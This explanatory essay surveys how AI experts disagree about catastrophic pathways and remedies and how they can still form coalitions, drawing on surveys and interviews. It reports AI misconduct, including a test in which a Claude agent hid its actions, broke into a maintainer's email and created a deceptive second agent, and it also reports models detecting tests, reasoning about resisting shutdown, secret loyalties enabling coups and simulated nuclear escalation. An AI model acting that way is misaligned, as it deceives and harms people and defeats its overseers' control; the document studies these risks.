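# How AI experts disagree about catastrophic risks and remedies, and how they can still form a coalition

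## What the experts disagree about and what a coalition needs

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think that AI could cause mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. They disagree about how such a catastrophe would happen, how likely it is and what would prevent it. Some expect AI systems to pursue goals that nobody intended, some worry more about people using AI as a weapon, and some worry more about power slowly shifting away from ordinary people. One researcher may also think that a safeguard proposed by another would create a new danger. Even so, researchers who disagree on these questions have signed the same public statements and supported many of the same policies.

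### Frontier AI in late 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the companies that build them. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, while most older AI did one, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Today's systems are built on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train them further to follow instructions, use software tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The leading models of November 2026 include GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and Gemini 4 from Google, and Chinese companies have strong models too. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared recent releases on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. They ranked Astra first, though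 they thought it bad at software engineering.

These systems have changed quickly. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) says the first model to write generally correct code by default appeared in November 2025. By April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, that could find security holes in software and work out how to exploit them. The company called it too dangerous to release. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a version that blocks security work, and three days later the US government placed Fable 5 under export controls.

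Experts who disagree about what AI can do may each have fair evidence about the same systems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before release, the newest versions solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. In 30 hours, they also rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous result in number theory, in a form that a computer can check. AI has done less well at ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

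### Who counts as an expert

An expert on AI risk, broadly defined, is someone whose research or professional work bears on how AI systems behave, how fast they improve or how institutions could govern them. Machine learning researchers build the systems and study how they learn. Safety researchers study how the systems could fail dangerously and how to prevent it. Forecasters estimate when future developments will happen and how likely they are. Governance scholars study the laws, treaties and company rules that might apply, and ethics scholars study whom AI harms and who should answer for it.

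Nobody has all of this knowledge. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defined experts as people in universities, industry and safety research with graduate-level training in machine learning or at least a year of professional experience in it. Many who knew the algorithms well had barely heard of basic ideas in safety research, while the safety researchers were somewhat weaker on the harder parts of machine learning. These gaps matter because a claim about catastrophe is partly about engineering and partly about politics. An engineer may know better than anyone whether a training method works but have no special knowledge of whether governments would notice a failure in time.

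Official bodies have dealt with this by consulting a wide range of people. More than 100 experts from many disciplines contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Including more people brings in more of the relevant knowledge, but also more disagreement.

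Many AI experts hold combinations of views that fit neither of the two camps that public debate tends to put them in. The "ethics" camp cares about present harms such as biased software, and the "alignment" camp cares about human extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) treats this division as a caricature of a real difference. People in the alignment community generally think it will eventually be possible to build autonomous systems that humans cannot control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. But experts also disagree about whether companies should publish their models openly, whether the companies hold too much power, and whether recent progress is a step change. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, likewise describes a range of competing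 voices and ideologies.

### Pathways and remedies

A catastrophic pathway is a chain of causes by which AI could lead to a catastrophe. For example, a small group might learn from an AI system how to make a dangerous virus, then produce and release it before health services could respond. The evidence is stronger for some pathways than for others. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, notes that some risks from the most capable systems have already led to harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe.

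A remedy is any proposed measure to lower the risk, whether technical, legal, commercial or diplomatic. For example, Anthropic offers its newest model in two versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations in those fields must apply for access to Mythos.

A remedy works by blocking a step on the way to catastrophe, so a remedy that helps on one pathway may do nothing on another. Safeguards like Anthropic's could stop the group with the virus at its first step. They would do little against a group using another model that its developer has published for anyone to download and alter. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, highlights these open-weight models in its account of the international report because their misuse is harder to prevent and trace. The account also covers legal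 requirements for companies, tools that detect AI-generated content, and stronger infrastructure to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

### Agreement on diagnosis, priority and action

Experts may agree or disagree about three aspects of AI risk. The first is the diagnosis, meaning what will go wrong and how. The second is priority, meaning how much attention and money the danger deserves compared with other problems. The third is action, meaning what to do next.

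People can agree on a diagnosis, a priority or an action without agreeing on the other two. Suppose a cyclist petitions the council to resurface a street full of potholes. The baker doesn't know what caused the potholes and would rather have better street lights, but signs because a smooth road would be good for deliveries. The baker and the cyclist agree only on the action. A retired engineer thinks, like the cyclist, that the potholes are the street's worst problem, but the engineer blames a leaking pipe and the cyclist blames heavy lorries, so they agree on the priority but not the diagnosis. The engineer's sister shares the engineer's diagnosis but has a different priority, because she thinks the council should mend the school roof first. Two neighbours who both blame the lorries and consider the problem urgent can still disagree about whether to resurface the road or close it to lorries.

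Researchers who study AI experts' views have had to draw similar distinctions. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, asked safety experts how AI might cause a catastrophe and, separately, what the field should do about it, and found them more divided on important questions than an outsider might guess. Field borrowed a scheme that separates objections about priority from technical objections. The claim that advanced AI is too far off to worry about is an objection about priority, while the claim that people can always switch off a misbehaving system is a technical one. The categories can overlap. Field classes the view that people overstate catastrophic risks as an objection about priority, although someone could hold that view purely because of a technical judgment about what AI can do.

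Experts' priorities depend on their values as well as on how likely they think each risk is. According to Bristow and colleagues, alignment research mostly reflects concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research gives more weight to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Two researchers could therefore agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about how much of a research budget should go to preventing it. More evidence about AI might not resolve that disagreement.

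Beliefs about remedies also divide people, and a dispute over an Australian road shows how much those beliefs matter. The Bloomfield Track runs through a World Heritage rainforest in the far north of the country, and people have long argued over whether to keep it open. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, group the disputants by what they value, what they believe the road does and what they want. Pragmatists care most about the local community, believe the road serves it, and want to keep the road. Preservationists care most about the environment, believe the road harms it, and want the road closed. Optimists also put the environment first, but they believe the road could help it, for instance if tourism made more people care about the forest, so they want to keep the road.

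The Optimists share the Preservationists' main value but disagree with them about a policy's effects, so they side with people whose main value they do not share. Similarly, two AI researchers who both fear a loss of human control may disagree about a law because one expects it to slow dangerous work and the other expects it to lead people to do that work in secret. Either might find a better ally on that law in someone who worries about jobs or the power of large companies.

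Diagnosis and action are related, though. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews research on how movements define a problem, propose a solution and urge people to act. Members of a movement who agree that something is a problem often dispute who or what is to blame. The paper also reports some evidence that a group's account of the causes narrows the range of solutions it finds reasonable. If that holds for AI experts, those with different diagnoses can still agree on a common measure, but each will start with a different range of solutions they find reasonable.

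### Consensus and coalition

In a coalition, separate parties press for a shared demand while keeping their other differences. This differs from consensus, in which people hold the same view of what is true or what matters most. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) defines coalitions as collaborations in which distinct organisations pool resources to pursue shared goals. With AI, many of the parties are individual scientists, who may have little to pool beyond their names and reputations, but they also remain distinct when they work together.

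Consensus alone does not produce a coalition. People can agree that a danger is grave and still do nothing about it, which is why Benford and Snow separate winning agreement from getting people to act. People who share a belief can also want opposite things. A forum post, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, describes three sides: "doomers", who fear extinction; "realists", who think that extinction should not be a big worry now but that AI poses other serious risks; and "boosters", who play those risks down. On almost every important issue, two sides agree against the third. For example, doomers and boosters agree that AI is advancing extremely fast, but this gives them little basis for a joint campaign if one side wants to slow the advance and the other wants to benefit from it.

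A coalition also doesn't have to wait for consensus, which may never come. When a citizens' jury of twelve considered the future of a road called the Bloomfield Track, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors at the start. By the end seven wanted to close the road, so discussion had changed opinions a lot but left the jury divided. Dryzek and Niemeyer point out that parties to a dispute often accept a result that is nobody's favourite because they fear the alternative. An environmental group, for example, may accept "responsible development" if irresponsible development is otherwise likely. Such acceptance is enough for joint action, but it can be fragile. Dryzek and Niemeyer discuss the philosopher John Rawls's argument that a bargain based on the balance of power would tend to collapse when the balance shifted.

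Dryzek and Niemeyer recommend meta-consensus, a middle ground between full consensus and a mere bargain. The parties still disagree, but each accepts that the others' values are legitimate and their beliefs reasonable. An ethics scholar would only have to accept that a sensible person could think an AI takeover likely, and a safety researcher would only have to accept that a sensible person could think biased software deserves attention first. This is much easier for people than changing their minds, but partisans who would rather fight may still refuse.

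Research on coalitions is mixed on how much more they need. Van Dyke and Amos report that compatible ideologies are among the most important conditions for a coalition to form, and that groups with broadly similar goals sometimes fail to join forces because of some other belief. They also conclude that the overlap needed depends on the kind of coalition, and that less may be enough for a casual or temporary alliance. A review from the Public Welfare Foundation (2025), a US grant-maker, similarly distinguishes coordination among allies, who share core beliefs about policy, from coordination among rivals, who may see the issue in fundamentally different ways but are committed to addressing it. It describes "coalitions of convenience" as short-lived alliances around a specific threat or opportunity. Most of this research concerns campaigning organisations rather than scientists, so it is only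 a guide to what might happen among AI experts.

How much agreement joint action needs probably depends on the action as well as on the people. Signing a one-sentence statement commits people to little and may require only a shared wish. A treaty that held back profitable research for years would require more agreement, because its supporters would have to decide what counts as a breach, which exceptions to allow and when to lift the restrictions. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's warning that people who accept the same principle for different reasons may have accepted slightly different principles, and that they tend to discover this just when they need the principle to settle a hard case.

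## The main accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe

Experts describe five main ways AI could cause a catastrophe. AI systems with the wrong goals could take control; people could use AI for biological or cyber attacks; a small group could use it to seize power; people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces them; or competition could push companies and governments into reckless decisions or war. Some scholars doubt all five, either because they expect society to have time to adjust or because they think the harm AI already does matters more.

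### Misaligned systems take control

The starkest version of this account comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the problem for two decades. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything from science to war, will kill everybody if anyone builds it with methods like today's. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter essay they wrote with colleagues, gives the reasoning step by step.

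MIRI expects AI to pass quickly through the human level, as it did in the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Companies also want AI that can finish long, difficult tasks, and a system that does this well has to keep working towards an outcome despite obstacles. MIRI thinks nobody knows how to choose that outcome reliably. Engineers adjust a vast network of numbers until it behaves well in training, but many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat that served them well only until they invented junk food.

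A wrong goal could be dangerous even if it sounded harmless, because very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps, a pattern called instrumental convergence. Suppose an AI's only goal is to move a ball up a hill. It can't move the ball after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since with a new goal it might leave the ball where it is. More energy and computers would help it, and so would having no rivals. An AI whose goal was to maximise a company's profits would have reason to take almost all the same steps. Neither AI would need to hate people or fear death to take them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, similarly warned in September 2026 that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI'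 explains how humanity could end*).

At the end of MIRI's scenario, the AI behaves well until it is strong enough to defeat humanity, then takes the land, energy and materials that people need to live. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

Paul Christiano fears a similar outcome but is less certain of it. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers, and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. In November Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a yearly series that Hinton hosts in Toronto. In *'Sock puppets'*, the journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reports Christiano's main worry, which is that training rewards an AI for getting a high score rather than for helping people. If a rater can't tell a right answer from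 one that only looks right, both earn the same score. Training can therefore teach a system to fool its raters, who will catch less of this as AI becomes more capable than they are.

Christiano's example was a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute earlier in 2026. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. The agent treated a person as an obstacle to its task, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, though one test can't show that an AI wants power.

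In *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" on Earth and a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one citizen trying to stop the US military. He called the risk of this within three years high, and "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as fast as possible. In an interview a few days later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave estimates for the next year alone. He put the risk of a takeover nearer 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence at about one in three if development did not slow. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a higher figure of perhaps 20%, but for a wider range of harms that includes collateral damage.

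Christiano also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Wells's subtitle gave this as a prediction that AI "will probably kill most of us". That is a stronger claim, because the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below half.

Many critics accept that training might fail to give AI the right goals but reject the claim that it will almost certainly produce fatal ones. Collier's *More Was Possible* says that Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED), only partly explains some of its premises. A comment apparently by Collier, under a reply called *Contra Collier on IABIED*, agrees that there is "an unacceptably high chance" that everyone might die, but not that every current plan must fail. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a forum review, is sympathetic to the book's claim about today's techniques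 but doubts that it justifies the unqualified title. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* is more hostile and accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their conclusion in their definition of intelligence.

People who work on the technical problem are divided too. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Resolution, debated Yudkowsky in August 2026. Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence was beyond current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones (posting as evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*).

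The good behaviour of today's models is reassuring only to the extent that it would last once they had real power. MIRI thinks tests can't settle this, just as an employer couldn't learn from a board game whether a candidate would abuse high office. Christiano adds that AI systems can already recognise some tests and adjust their behaviour to suit (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

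### People use AI for biological or cyber attacks

In the misuse account, people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, so the AI needs no goals of its own. Its proponents include Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and several AI companies, which restrict the information their models provide about dangerous viruses. Very few people want to kill millions, and most of those who do lack the skill. An AI model trained on the scientific literature could supply some of that skill. A would-be attacker finds a model without safeguards, or bypasses the safeguards on one that has them, and uses it to plan the work and fix mistakes in the laboratory. The attacker then produces the pathogen and releases it.

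Critics doubt that advice from an AI is enough to make a biological weapon. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argues that making them depends on hands-on skill and well-run teams, which written instructions can't replace. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its anthrax attacks in 1993 failed. It later killed people with sarin, a nerve gas.

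Tests of AI have given some support to each side. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in a study for the RAND Corporation, asked teams to plan a biological attack. Teams with a language model did not produce measurably more workable plans than teams with only the internet, but the models tested are now several generations old. Götting and colleagues (2025), in *Virology Capabilities Test*, gave experts and AI models practical laboratory questions. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. This suggests that AI can supply some of the troubleshooting knowledge that used to come only with experience. Critics now put more emphasis on the need for manual skill, equipment and organisation.

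AI can do much of the work of a cyber attack itself, because the whole task takes place on computers. It could search software for flaws, write programs to exploit them and attack many targets at once, including hospitals and power grids. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded.

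Critics reply that defenders can use the same tools to find the flaws first. That argument is stronger for a large technology company, which can repair its software in days, than for a hospital whose equipment hasn't been updated in years. Much more would also have to go wrong after a successful break-in to cause mass death, so cyber attacks may matter most in combination with another danger, such as the theft of a powerful AI model.

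### A small group seizes power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people might use AI to take over a country. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and those people can refuse. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

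In this account, one person or a small group seizes power once AI is good enough to replace soldiers, officials and strategists. A head of state might have AI systems built that obey one person rather than the law. A company executive or an engineer could also build a secret loyalty into a model, which might later spread through the army and the civil service and behave normally until the coup. Or a single AI project could get so far ahead that only its leaders had the best weapons designs, hacking tools and political advice.

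One objection is that no group would get far enough ahead to seize power. If rival companies and governments had similar AI, they could expose a plot or resist it. Armed forces are also usually slow to hand critical work to a new technology. MIRI objects instead that no group could direct a superintelligence at all, and compares building one to setting off a "global suicide bomb" that kills its maker along with everyone else. This objection is weaker against a coup that uses less capable AI, which might be able to run a surveillance system but not to outwit its owners.

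### People gradually lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any coup or AI takeover. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI does most work more cheaply than people, companies that keep human staff lose business to those that don't. Governments come to get their revenue from AI-run industry, so they have less reason to listen to voters. AI also makes more of the books, films and conversation that shape what people want.

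Each of these changes makes the others harder to stop. Companies that no longer depend on human workers can lobby for rules that suit them, and a public that gets its news and advice from AI may not object. Eventually people can't regain their influence, and may be unable to get even food and shelter. This could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

Some economists reject the step in which people become unnecessary. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could still find well-paid work even if AI were better at everything, because computing power would be scarce and best used where AI's advantage was greatest. MIRI, which fears a sudden takeover, answers a similar argument by saying that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars. Another objection is that people would see the change coming and use their votes, property and AI advisers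 to stop it. That is plausible while they still have all three, but a country that rejected AI labour might fall behind its neighbours, so voters could see the problem and still feel unable to act.

### Competition leads to unsafe deployment or war

Competition could also cause a catastrophe, because a developer that stops to test its system may lose to one that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically. Each team has some level of skill and chooses the level of care that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. Care slows a team down but makes its AI more likely to be safe, and the first team to finish decides the outcome for everyone. More teams, or more hostility between them, can make disaster more likely. Better information about rivals can too, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to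 take less care.

Christiano describes the same pressure in real companies and, as Gibbs reports, warns that the thought "if I don't do this, someone else will" could produce a "race to the bottom". Even a wish to be careful can lead a company to race. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying the company was racing because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory.

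The race between states could end in war. If a government expects AI to give its rival lasting military superiority, it might attack before that happens. Governments might also hand military decisions to AI because people are too slow, and two such systems could then escalate a crisis in ways nobody intended. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models as the leaders of rival countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. These were simulations with older, general-purpose models, so the study is stronger evidence that governments should test such systems than that a real crisis would go the same way.

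Critics doubt that racing has to make products less safe, because customers, insurers and courts can punish a careless company. For example, the self-driving car company Cruise lost its California licence to carry passengers without a driver after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Its owner later closed the service, while its more cautious rival Waymo grew. Such punishment works when accidents are small enough to learn from and the careless company pays for them, but it would not help much if the first serious accident were a catastrophe.

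### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, question a premise that most of these accounts share. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from what organisations use it for. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and armies to take similarly long to reorganise, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

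They also argue that a very capable system need not be a powerful one. People decide what an AI can access, and they can monitor it and cut it off. A system would have to prove itself on less important work before anyone gave it control of something important. This is their main reason for regarding a takeover as speculative. On misuse, they point out that a model asked to write an email can't distinguish a salesperson from a fraudster, so they would rely more on other defences, such as email filters. They take inequality and the concentration of power more seriously, which puts them closer to people who worry about those dangers than the label "sceptic" suggests.

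Their distinction between ability and use has held up well in one respect, since models that can handle the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem still fall short at ordinary office work. Their argument about control has held up less well. The Claude agent in Christiano's example deceived someone outside the test it was taking, even though nobody had put it in charge of anything important. A system that can recognise a test could also earn trust on small tasks without being safe on large ones.

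### Present harms

Some scholars of AI ethics object to discussing future catastrophe at all. In March 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They wrote that the letter focused on imagined risks and ignored harms that particular companies were already causing, including exploiting workers, taking people's work as training data and concentrating power in a few hands. They also objected to talk of AI "minds" because it hides the people who make the decisions and should answer for them.

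A scandal in the Netherlands shows the kind of harm they mean. Over several years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system that included nationality as a factor. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Officials caused this harm without any superintelligence, by trusting a flawed system and giving people little chance to challenge it.

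The critique depends on values as well as on how likely extinction is. It also makes the factual claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about the public, but it doesn't show whether legislators or research funders, who have limited time and money, are distracted.

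### Where the pathways meet and part

The pathways share several early steps. A takeover, a coup and gradual disempowerment all require AI that can do most of what people do. Misuse requires less, since a model that is excellent at virology but poor at office work could still help an attacker. Every account involves weak oversight. Engineers might miss a wrong goal, a company a dangerous customer, or a parliament a secret loyalty. Racing makes all of this more likely because it leaves less time for checking.

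The accounts can also connect at later steps. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against one another. The public might not be able to tell whether AI, a government or a company was to blame. One of the situations Christiano fears most combines racing with a takeover. In it, the United States decides that further development is unsafe, but a rival state already has the technology, so American leaders must choose between continuing work they consider dangerous and stopping alone.

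The outcomes are harder to combine. The same system can't carry out a takeover and a successful coup at once, because it would have to disobey its owners in the first and obey them in the second. A group might still seize a country with AI and lose control of the AI a year later. Gradual disempowerment takes years of people living alongside very capable AI, which a sudden takeover would cut short.

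A forecaster who is nearly certain of one outcome can't also think a different one is likely. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments fail to act, which leaves less than 10% for all other outcomes, including a dictator ruling with obedient AI. People who think alignment may succeed can assign more probability to catastrophes that come after it. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, someone who appears to be the philosopher William MacAskill expects people to ruin the future "even if alignment is fine".

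### How safety researchers divide

Safety researchers are split on these questions too. McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and the research organisation FAR.AI published the interviews. Seven accepted the story of a misaligned takeover to some degree, and two rejected it. The other eight did not necessarily reject it, because McLean did not cover every subject with everyone.

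Alex Turner pointed out that language models usually understand what people mean, unlike the AI in older stories, which acts like a genie that grants wishes too literally. A person can ask a model for a short program in a few words and get roughly what they had in mind. Turner thought an AI takeover was possible only if a human asked for one. Adam Gleave argued that an AI could succeed in taking over. He asked people to imagine a thousand copies of themselves working without rest, and noted that the team behind Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably had no more than a hundred members.

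Other experts worried about different outcomes. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at about 5%, because people whose labour is worth nothing may have no guaranteed minimum income. Daniel Filan imagined an economy that AI runs for itself, with humans confined to something like a wildlife reserve. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI would enter banking and law without learning to follow their rules. People would then lose trust in those institutions, as in a bank run, and the economy could collapse.

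The experts also disagreed about where the danger would come from. Four blamed carelessness at the big AI companies, while one was more worried about people misusing models that anyone can download. Belrose thought the benefits of such models outweighed the risk from terrorists. Richard Ngo expected the line between misalignment and misuse to blur.

These numbers show that people who share a field and a broad concern can expect very different catastrophes, but they don't measure how common each view is among safety researchers. McLean chose interviewees partly for their variety of opinion, and all of them took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the most pessimistic view is missing. The interviews also predate the AI agents that now alarm Christiano.

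Four of the 17 leaned strongly towards the view that any catastrophe would come from a chain of events too complicated to predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* similarly describes most people in AI safety, including the reviewer, as "uncertain and confused". Holly Elmore, another of McLean's interviewees, did not think a worried person needed to pick a pathway. She said she would assume AI could cause such problems unless she had a reason to think it could not, and that she found that possibility unacceptable.

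## What surveys of experts show

Surveys of many more people than McLean interviewed give a better idea of how common each view is. Their results seem to conflict, but much of the difference comes from whom each team asked and what the questions were. In a study published in June 2026, experts gave most of the AI risks on a long list at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. In another, published three months earlier, only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future, as their main worry.

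### A panel rates 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Every participant had worked in a relevant job for at least two years or produced at least three substantial pieces of research on AI risk and governance.

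The panel rated 24 risks. Some match the pathways already described, such as weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, competition between developers, and AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Others are more familiar, such as fraud, discrimination, loss of privacy and environmental harm. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

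For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Someone who thought AI fraud would do a lot of damage but probably not wreck an economy might put 50 points on substantial, 40 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. The catastrophic level included more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or harms that are hard to count, such as a total surveillance state, so it covered both human extinction and a cyberattack that cost banks $150 billion but killed nobody. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already do more damage than that every year.

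The experts first imagined "business as usual", in which companies and governments take no extra measures against AI risks. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21% and power centralisation at 18%. Adding these figures together would not give an overall risk, because one disaster could count under several headings. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) wrongly turned a chance of about one in five into "one in five" scientists.

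Experts rated dangerous capabilities as the top risk, but this rating is one of the least informative about what they expect to happen. Saeri and colleagues defined dangerous capabilities as abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. An expert who fears terrorists and one who fears a rogue AI could therefore both rate this risk highly while disagreeing about almost every step towards the catastrophe.

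The experts then estimated the risks again, assuming "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Their estimates fell for every risk, but five stayed above 10%. Three were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment). The estimate for competition fell by more than half, to 7%. One expert thought power centralisation would persist because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

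The panel expected sensible measures to help, but the results don't show which measures each expert had in mind. The team kept the description short to avoid steering people's answers, so one expert may have imagined strict licences for AI companies and another a little more testing.

### Different fears, similar views on who should act

Saeri and colleagues also asked each panel member to choose the three risks that worried them most. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Power centralisation appeared on 23.5% and large-scale disinformation on 22.1%. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists, so even the most common choice appeared only about twice as often as chance would predict.

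The panel agreed much more about who should deal with the risks. Experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI got a median score of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. The team counted scores as a consensus only when at least 90% fell within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly. The scores for developers met both conditions on most risks. The panel considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but gave them moderate responsibility at most.

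The question format explains part of this contrast. If everyone thought the same six risks were equally grave, they would still have to leave three off their lists, and their choices would look divided. A five-point scale makes agreement easier. But the experts could have put the main burden on the businesses that use AI, or on the public, and they didn't. The Delphi process didn't simply make everyone agree, either, since after three rounds they still differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe was.

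This agreement has limits. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of a duty to act, the ability to act and a share in causing the harm, so two experts might give governments a 5 for different reasons, one because protecting the public is governments' job and the other because only governments can make a company stop. The team also didn't ask which measures would work, so the panel may have agreed on who should act while disagreeing widely about what they should do.

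### An open question to thousands of researchers

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 replies from June and July 2024. Of the respondents, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

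No single worry dominated. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and jobs with 7.1%. Existential risk got 3.4%, less than hype at 5.1%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and that a few powerful voices have given extreme threats too much prominence.

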